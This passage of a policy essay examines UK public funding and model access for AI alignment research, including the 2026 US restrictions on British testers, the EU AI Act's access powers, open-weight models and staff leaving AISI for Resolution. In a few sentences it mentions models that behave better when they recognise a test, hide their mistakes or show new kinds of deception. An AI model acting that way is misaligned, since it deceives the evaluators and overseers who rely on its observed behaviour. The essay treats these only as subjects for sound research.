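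AISI's own staff get much better access than ordinary customers. AISI has said that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access for work on their safeguards, including non-public tools and details. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that AISI assessed between 2023 and 2025.

All of this is voluntary. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026 the government would not say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, declining to give a "running commentary" (Parallel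 Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute also has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind that covers research. This is closer to what alignment researchers need than an agreement to test finished models, because research may require months of work on the same model.

Such agreements probably do little for the Alignment Project's grantees. In public descriptions, the access goes to AISI, usually for its own evaluations. Grantees work for universities, companies and non-profits, so they would get access only if a developer agreed to include them. AISI staff could perhaps run experiments for grantees, but the alignment team that knew the projects best has left. AI Forge is meant to give university researchers direct access, which would be a better arrangement, but that programme has been slow to start.

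Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* against AISI becoming a research funder, because the role could overstretch its technical staff. They are right about ordinary grants, which a science agency could manage just as well. But a science agency would struggle to negotiate access to an unreleased model. If AISI funds any outside research, it should probably fund projects that depend on its relationships with developers.

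### The 2026 dispute over British access

Those relationships proved fragile in the autumn of 2026. The US government had already restricted foreign access to American models once that year. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June.

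Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the order applied even to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

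At that point AISI still seemed to have privileged access. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that it had been one of only a few organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, and AISI was not one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before.

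AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also said that AISI talked to Anthropic and other companies every day.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico relied on a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters story carried by CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg,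 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the US official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

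#### Was Mythos 5.1 part of the block?

Mint suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. That may be true, but the press reports don't give the date of the request, which could have come after the release. The official's description of a general policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the American review of that model had already finished. Mythos 5 adds to the confusion because AISI was allowed to test it even though it too was restricted to selected US organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

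At the time, people disagreed about how significant the Mythos 5.1 decision was. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who said that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. The article also gives the opposite view, that withholding one model might be an isolated decision. The later report about the White House made that view less convincing, whatever had happened with Mythos 5.1.

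#### How the block ended

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and that developers could again give models to AISI before releasing them. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of talks with the US government and the developers to retain access. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Narayan was confident about the latest models, but said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence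 of any outcome".

His example proved little, because the White House's reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI therefore has early access to OpenAI's models again. The results do not show whether it has received Mythos 5.1.

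Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access was restored after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer. The Telegraph report appeared 40 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

A delay of a few weeks is serious for an institute meant to find dangers before a model's release. It matters much less for a two-year alignment project, which could wait for the American review to finish. Unpredictability is a greater problem for researchers, who can't plan projects around access that another government may withdraw without warning. The June order was worse for them than the September request because it cut off ordinary paying customers too. A grantee using Fable 5 through a normal account would have lost it for 18 days, whatever AISI had negotiated.

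### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could greatly improve outside scrutiny, since embedded evaluators could look at models and safety practices before the public knows about them. Companies would also find it harder to choose which results outsiders saw.

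Embedding evaluators in companies would not give alignment researchers the access they need. An evaluator would check whether the company was developing a model safely, while an alignment researcher might want to spend a year retraining that model to test a new method. The researcher also needs to choose the question, make many failed attempts and publish the method, which an evaluator who had to judge a model within weeks could rarely do.

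Evaluators and researchers could still help each other. If an evaluator found that a model behaved better when it recognised a test, a researcher could look for the cause. The companies would have to let the evaluator describe the problem to the researcher, and they would have to provide a suitable model to study. A pledge to give evaluators access does not automatically include either.

### What the EU can demand

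The European Commission has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, either to investigate a risk across the EU or to judge whether the provider is obeying the law when the documents and information are not enough. It can ask for access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

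These powers exist to enforce the Act, and they benefit researchers only indirectly. A university scientist appointed as an expert by the Commission might see parts of a model that no other academic could, but would be answering the Commission's questions. The Act gives publicly funded researchers no right to use a model for their own studies.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for such a right. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks to the public. A similar rule for AI could let a public body vet alignment projects and then require a developer to support them. It would need strong security rules, because leaking a frontier model's weights would be much more dangerous than leaking data about social media posts.

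Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", according to Hurel and colleagues. Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without the usual safeguards. The code does not define sufficient access, so evaluators and companies can disagree about what the promise means. As with embedded evaluators, this access is mainly for assessing risks rather than developing alignment methods.

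A legal right of access may also be less effective when the developer is American. If the US government forbade a company to share a model abroad, a European or British demand for access would conflict with that order. The company might comply with the demand, fight it in court or keep the model off the European market. Legislation would give the UK more bargaining power than it has now, but it could not guarantee access.

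### Open-weight models and their lag

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can prompt it, fine-tune it and examine all of its activations without asking anyone. Other teams can repeat the experiments on the same version years later. A foreign government can restrict future releases, but it can't disable a copy already on a university's computers, so researchers wouldn't lose access as Fable 5 users did in June.

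The drawback is that open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, although the gap has narrowed. In the AI Security Institute's tests on cyber tasks, two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

For many grants, a lag of this size is acceptable. If the lag stayed at seven months, a team that started a two-year project today could spend the last 17 months studying open-weight models at least as capable as today's best closed ones. The lag would be a bigger problem for a project on a new kind of deception that appeared in a closed model released last week.

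The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and models with equal scores can still have different flaws because companies train on different data and with different rewards. A method that stopped DeepSeek's model from hiding its mistakes might fail on Claude or GPT. Baines and colleagues faced the same limitation, and a smaller capability gap would not remove it. Most developers that publish weights keep their training data and checkpoints private, so researchers still cannot examine how the model developed during training.

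Size is another obstacle. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A team would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it, and several times as many for full fine-tuning. The 110-billion-parameter model that Baines and colleagues used would fit on two. Cloud credits are therefore more valuable for open-weight research than they first appear, because they can pay for the chips that larger models require.

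Supporters of open weights think they improve safety in general. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an open letter which argues that they let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. But open weights also help criminals. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for phishing and malware whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on malicious data. A government can fund research on models that are already public without settling this argument, but it would have to settle it before paying a company to release the weights of a more dangerous model.

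### Models trained by the state

A government could also train a model itself and give researchers full access to it, including the training data and every checkpoint. Switzerland did something similar on a modest scale in September 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and methods. Researchers can trace such a model's behaviour back to its training documents, which they cannot do with most commercial models.

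Apertus is far from the frontier, and matching the frontier would be extremely expensive. The Centre for Future Generations' European laboratory would try to do it for more than €30 billion, and the state-run data centres that Hammond proposed would have gone further. By contrast, the £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI" that the UK minister listed in the Lords in June is split between British AI firms (£500 million) and a hardware plan (£1.1 billion). This spending may give British researchers more compute, but it does not in itself give them a frontier model.

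A cheaper option would be a series of medium-sized models trained only for alignment research. A public laboratory could save frequent checkpoints, publish all the data, and train several versions with a known fault to see which methods find or remove it. These models would be very useful for studying how training creates motives and habits, though they would not show how a superhuman system behaves. Many teams could share the cost of one set of models.

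### Security as a condition of access

Companies have good reasons not to send their weights to every researcher who asks. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, after which nobody could recall them. A similar leak of a current frontier model could give criminals or a hostile state a powerful hacking tool with safeguards they could remove.

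Hurel and colleagues list seven main risks of outside access, including theft of the model, theft of the knowledge needed to build a similar one, tampering and accidental exposure. Two others are common problems at universities, where attackers may steal a researcher's login details or an account may stay open after the project ends. Prompt-only access also carries some risk. A competitor can use huge numbers of answers to train an imitation, and the probabilities that save a researcher 9,600 prompts make this easier. Security researchers have also extracted part of a commercial model through its ordinary interface.

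The usual precautions are to give each person only the access they need, for a limited time, and to assume that an attacker will eventually get in. For example, a researcher who studies one group of activations may need to read them for three months but never to download the full weights. These precautions should make companies more willing to share, but someone has to set up the permissions, watch for unusual activity and close the account on time.

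A small grantee can rarely do all this alone. Suppose a team has the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 for two years and needs two security specialists who each cost £80,000 a year. They would cost £320,000, or 71% of the grant, before the team paid for a secure room or any research. A permanent secure room would also be hard to justify under the fund's limits on equipment. Even a rich university would struggle to resist a determined foreign intelligence service.

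The practical answer is a secure facility that many projects share. AISI, a national laboratory or the developer itself could run it, and an experiment might work like this:

1. The team develops its code on an open-weight model in its own office.
2. Reviewers check that the code does what the proposal describes and will not copy weights or training secrets.
3. Staff at the facility run it on the frontier model, or supervise the researchers while they do so.
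4. The researchers take away their measurements, after a check for sensitive information, but the model stays inside.

A shared secure facility would let researchers run white-box experiments and keep the results, but not the weights. It would spread the cost of guards, secure computers and specialists over dozens of grants. Work would be slower, since researchers often change an experiment several times a day, and less private, since whoever runs the facility would see their ideas early. If a developer ran it, the developer could also delay an awkward result by calling it sensitive. A public operator with a fixed deadline for security reviews would be better.

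A public facility would still need developers to hand over their models, and for American models it would probably need the US government's approval. In return, the British government could offer, for example, researchers whose findings improve the company's next model and a building that protects the weights better than the company's own offices. That might persuade a developer. But after the events of 2026, it would be unwise for the facility to rely on one country's models. It should also be able to run the best open-weight models, so that research can continue if access stops again.

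## Whether public programmes can match others on staff, money and speed

A shared secure facility would need experienced researchers to run it and to negotiate with frontier developers. In 2026, several of the people best qualified for that work left AISI, and a philanthropic funder promised their new organisation far more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

### The departures from AISI

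Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced in May 2026 that he would leave. In his statement, *Reflections on AISI*, he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment research non-profit. He later told 80,000 Hours that the move was better for his partner, and that London and the Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work.

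In June he and his colleagues launched the non-profit as Sequent and later renamed it Resolution. The founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's Alignment Team, and more researchers from the team joined them. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on this. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

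The researchers who left government have not said that low pay or bureaucracy drove them out. Irving calls AISI his favourite job so far and is staying on as an adviser. He says it was slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, partly because it was small, and that growth made it only a little more bureaucratic. He also thinks AISI's results earned it more freedom from ordinary government procedure. His continuing role gives him reasons to be polite about AISI, but nothing public contradicts his account.

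### Who works on alignment at AISI now

In his statement, Irving invited experienced research directors to "do my job" but did not name a successor. There appears to be no public announcement of a new chief scientist or a new head of the Alignment Team. It is also unclear how many of the team stayed. In August 2026 UK AISI was still offering grantees the support of its Alignment Team, which may mean that some members remained or only that the website was out of date.

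AISI has other alignment groups. Its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from March 2026, describes an Alignment Red Team that looks for misalignment in frontier models and tries to trace it to deeper causes. Robert Kirk was the team's acting lead in late 2025, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Joseph Bloom was leading a Model Transparency team in May 2026, with Irving as its adviser, according to AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

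These groups can continue without the people who left. But a red team studies faults in existing models, which is close to AISI's testing work. The Alignment Team also worked on theory and helped economists and mathematicians turn their ideas into alignment projects. Unless AISI replaces those skills, its alignment work will probably become more like evaluation.

### The founders' case for an independent organisation

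Resolution's founders explain why they did not join a frontier developer. They do not discuss whether they could have built the same organisation inside AISI, so they mainly argue against working for companies.

Resolution wants good theoretical reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well in situations nobody can control. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to find one for them. It hopes to prove results under simplified assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

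The founders think no single approach is likely to succeed, so they want to pursue many, with each making up for what the others lack. For example, a game theorist might prove that a debate between two AI systems has a safe equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. The proof would be useless if training never reached that equilibrium in practice, and a specialist in learning theory could help find out whether it does.

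This kind of exchange is slow between separate organisations. In the scenario Irving considers most likely, superintelligence arrives within two to three years. Groups that shared ideas every six months would have only four to six chances to learn from one another in that time, while colleagues in one building could have that many conversations in a week.

A larger organisation can also spread the cost of security. Two security specialists would use up most of an average Alignment Project grant, but only about 0.4% of Resolution's guaranteed funding. Better security could persuade a developer to share a new model, but the founders acknowledge that it would not help if a government forbade the developer to share it. Resolution's Californian address offers limited protection against such a ban, because the US order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals who worked for American companies, and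 Resolution has researchers in London and Melbourne.

The founders also want to be free to raise the alarm, and think it will be easier "to be loud from the outside" if they find only obstacles to alignment. Irving has since told 80,000 Hours that their announcement put this badly, because it made the warning sound like a last resort. He now wants Resolution to publish obstacles and successes all the time, and points out that complexity theorists and physicists celebrate results that show why an approach fails. The founders also fear that inside a company, urgent work on current models would draw them towards the same narrow set of methods as everyone else.

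This is a good case for independence from companies, but researchers who talk every day may come to share the same mistakes, which would make their bets less independent than those of 60 separate teams. Resolution will try to prevent this by letting each research director choose staff and set the direction in one area, although all of them will report to Irving.

Resolution's funding could also threaten its independence. It has a single funder at first, and its founders expect more philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Donors whose wealth depends on a frontier developer's shares might not welcome a public warning about that developer's models. A government institute does not depend on such donors, though its researchers answer to ministers.

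### The sums side by side

In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Of that money, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much compute it needs. The firm part includes a small budget for grants to other organisations.

The table uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, from Hürriyet Daily News' conversion of the Budget money for AISI.

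| Funding | Pounds | US dollars | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | $36 million | One round, for projects of up to two years | Alignment and control research; includes company and charitable money |
| AISI's regular budget | £66 million | $89 million | Each financial year | Testing as well as alignment |
| Increase for AISI in the October 2026 Budget | £120 million | $161 million | Not stated | Testing as well as research, and technical standards |
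| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | £7.5 million | $10 million | Each year | Testing and standards as well as research |
| Resolution's firm grant | £80 million | $108 million | Not stated | Alignment research |
| Resolution's conditional grant | £39 million | $52 million | Not stated | Alignment research |
| A frontier developer's own alignment research | No comparable public figure found | | | |

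Resolution's whole grant is almost as large as the increase the UK government announced for all of AISI's work. The firm part alone is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. At that round's average of £450,000 per project, the firm part would have paid for nearly 180 projects, many more than the roughly 100 applications Irving had considered very promising.

AISI still has substantial funding, however. By its own figures, it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is at most £660,000 for each of them, although the money also has to cover policy staff, operations and other costs. If Resolution spent its firm £80 million over three years on an average of 60 people, it would have about £450,000 a year for each person. More importantly, Resolution can spend nearly all its money on alignment, while AISI also works on other areas. AISI lists seven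 examples of its research areas, including cyber misuse and the influence of AI on people's views. It does not publish how it divides its budget, but an equal split among the seven would give alignment about £9 million a year.

The size of AISI's increase also depends on the period the £120 million covers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify one, although it spreads another institute's £23 million over three years. If AISI received the £120 million in a single year, its budget would nearly triple, from £66 million to £186 million. Over three years, it would rise by £40 million a year, or about 60%. techUK, a trade association that had asked for more money for AISI, lists the same sum in its post-Budget *Budget Bytes* (2026), also without a period. According to an opinion article in Mint, AISI had already received £240 million in 2025.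 That would last between three and four years at £66 million a year, so it may be the source of the annual budget rather than extra money.

Public funding compares much less favourably in the US. Coefficient Giving has offered Resolution 16 times the current annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and alignment is only part of the centre's work.

#### What the companies spend

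Comparing public programmes fairly with frontier developers would require the developers' own figures for alignment research. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is public, but it funded work outside the company. Developers' internal spending would also be hard to count, because a method that makes a model follow instructions may be both alignment research and a product improvement.

Computing power gives some idea of the difference in scale. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in the UK's public research programmes, far more than most universities could offer. That figure is the value of the whole programme, which AISI shares with other users, and not its own budget. Microsoft planned to spend about 40 times as much, $80 billion, on infrastructure in a single year. Most of that infrastructure serves customers, so the total is a poor guide to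 spending on safety research. But a company of that size could give alignment researchers more computing power than any public institute has by using a small fraction of its own.

Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI agents that help with research, and on small and medium experiments, but it has ruled out large training runs. Its founders expect to need at least $1 billion if the agents can explore many ideas at once. Public programmes may face similar costs, since a grant that mainly covers salaries will be less useful if AI agents do much of the work.

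### Pay

AISI pays well by civil service standards. According to *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advertisement for research scientists and engineers, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, a technical allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level, which brings the total to roughly £167,000 ($224,000).

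Frontier developers can offer shares as well as a salary, which gives researchers a chance of becoming rich that a government cannot match. If a company gave a researcher shares worth £200,000 and their value tripled before the researcher sold them, that one award would bring in £600,000, more than four years of AISI's top salary. The shares could also become worthless.

The Centre for Future Generations estimates €500,000 a year per employee for its European laboratory. This is well over twice the salary and pension cost of AISI's highest-paid advertised post, though it is not a record of what companies pay.

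Public bodies now have to compete with non-profits too. Resolution says it pays well above what universities and other non-profits usually offer, though it will not match the shares available at frontier developers, so it also relies on people accepting less money to do work they consider more important. AISI can make the same appeal, and its staff get direct influence on government policy, but the appeal is easier to make when the pay gap is smaller.

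The advertised salaries help explain why senior researchers could be hard to replace, though they do not explain why Irving's team left. Irving says AISI finds it much easier to recruit talented junior people than senior ones, and that junior staff sometimes need advice from more experienced colleagues. Losing a few research leaders could therefore do more damage than losing the same number of other staff.

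### Seven months against six weeks

AISI published the Alignment Project's first awards on 19 February 2026, 204 days after the launch. Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It firmly committed about three times as much money as the Alignment Project, in roughly a fifth of the time.

AISI ran an open competition that drew more than 800 applications, while Coefficient Giving negotiated with one group of well-known researchers. Even on AISI's original timetable, decisions would have come 14 to 16 weeks after the launch.

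An open competition can also find people whom a funder does not know. An economist with no record in alignment could apply to AISI, but would have had little chance of getting a large private grant after a few conversations. Taxpayers have good reason to want a fair process too, but an open competition makes strong teams wait along with everyone else.

Some public funders already work faster than AISI did. For example, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now reviews proposals every quarter. A government could reserve part of an alignment budget for quick awards to established teams and spend the rest through open calls. This would bring it closer to Coefficient Giving's speed and still let it search for new people.

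Research can be slow even when a grant is awarded quickly. Resolution still has to hire most of its planned staff, and part of its funding depends on that hiring. Many of the Alignment Project's grantees already had university posts and could start sooner. Baines and colleagues, who had support from both funders, published their study of alignment midtraining about seven months after AISI announced its awards.

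### What remains when staff leave

Governments can recruit senior people from frontier developers, as AISI has done. Besides Irving, it hired Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who had led OpenAI's governance team, and technical staff from Anthropic. Keeping such people for decades may be unrealistic, but even a few years of their work can be valuable.

People who leave can also keep working on the same problem. Resolution intends to publish its research quickly by default, after checking whether it could help someone do harm, so governments and companies would benefit from its work without paying for it. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up most technical safety work because that work needed a developer's models and computing power. His time at AISI changed his mind. He now calls his earlier view "a bad take" and thinks there is much more room for independent research.

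When a researcher moves from AISI to Resolution, the world may lose little and the public money may still have been well spent, but AISI's programme loses someone who can judge proposals and advise grantees. Irving announced his departure about three months after the first awards, which were for projects that could last up to two years. Grantees who had expected regular help from the Alignment Team may now find it harder to get.

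Resolution's hiring could also make the shortage worse for others. Its founders do not currently plan to recruit researchers who need a lot of training, and they admit that competition for experienced people may hold back other new organisations. If public grants train beginners and private organisations then hire them, the public pays much of the cost of building the field. Universities have long accepted a similar arrangement, but it works less well for an institute that needs senior experts to question what frontier developers tell it.

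Companies also recruit the people who set up public programmes. Matt Clifford, who helped build AISI's forerunner and chaired ARIA for its first four years, gave up the ARIA post in September 2026 because of his job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that nobody has accused him of anything improper. His move still gives a frontier developer someone who knows unusually well how the British government makes decisions about AI.

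Private money can also go to public programmes. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million after more companies and charities joined it. The planned AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive more, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The offer suggests that developers will support a public laboratory on a large scale if they like its purpose, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their stated value and the lab will work on biological threats rather than alignment. Credits of £200 million for alignment would be more than seven times the Alignment Project's first round.

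Public spending may have helped Resolution win its grant from Coefficient Giving, because Resolution's leaders had gained experience running a government fund. It is impossible to tell whether they would have received the money without that experience.

### Authority, convening power and a long horizon

Governments have advantages that extra money cannot easily buy. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some governments listen only to other governments. AISI could present its own research abroad alongside findings from non-profits such as METR, and officials took the combined evidence more seriously than they would have taken the non-profits' findings alone. Working inside government also gave him close access to national security experts, and researchers need their knowledge to understand some of the risks.

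This influence can affect decisions quickly. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. Leung later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser while keeping her job at AISI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says that she reports directly to the Prime Minister. An important alignment result could therefore reach the Prime Minister through someone who understands the research. AISI cannot order companies to use that result, but a government can pass a law requiring them to, whereas Resolution can only try to persuade people.

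AISI used its convening power, the ability to bring together organisations that would not otherwise cooperate, to get three governments and several competing companies to support one selection process. Coefficient Giving alone could provide more money than the Alignment Project, but it would have found this harder. AISI's next step would be to use the same power to negotiate model access for grantees, which would help them more than another small donation.

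The evidence that public programmes can plan for the long term is weaker. AISI advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", and its budget has grown despite political change, but its leadership has been less stable. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Henry de Zoete took over and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the government has also scrapped the science department under which it founded AISI.

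Public alignment programmes have been less durable than the institutions that run them. NSF ended Safe Learning-Enabled Systems after two rounds, ARIA moved Safeguarded AI towards cybersecurity, and AISI dropped its planned second round of the Alignment Project. Some of these decisions may have been right, since funders should stop paying for research that no longer looks useful, but they make it hard to claim that governments have given alignment researchers steady support.

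Private funders have not shown that they can do better over decades. Resolution is only a few months old and has one funder. But Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was supporting alignment research before AISI existed, so the UK government does not have a longer record in this field.

In its Budget announcements, the government neither reserved part of AISI's extra £120 million for alignment nor said how many years the money will last. Doing both could give researchers from other fields more reason to stay in alignment.
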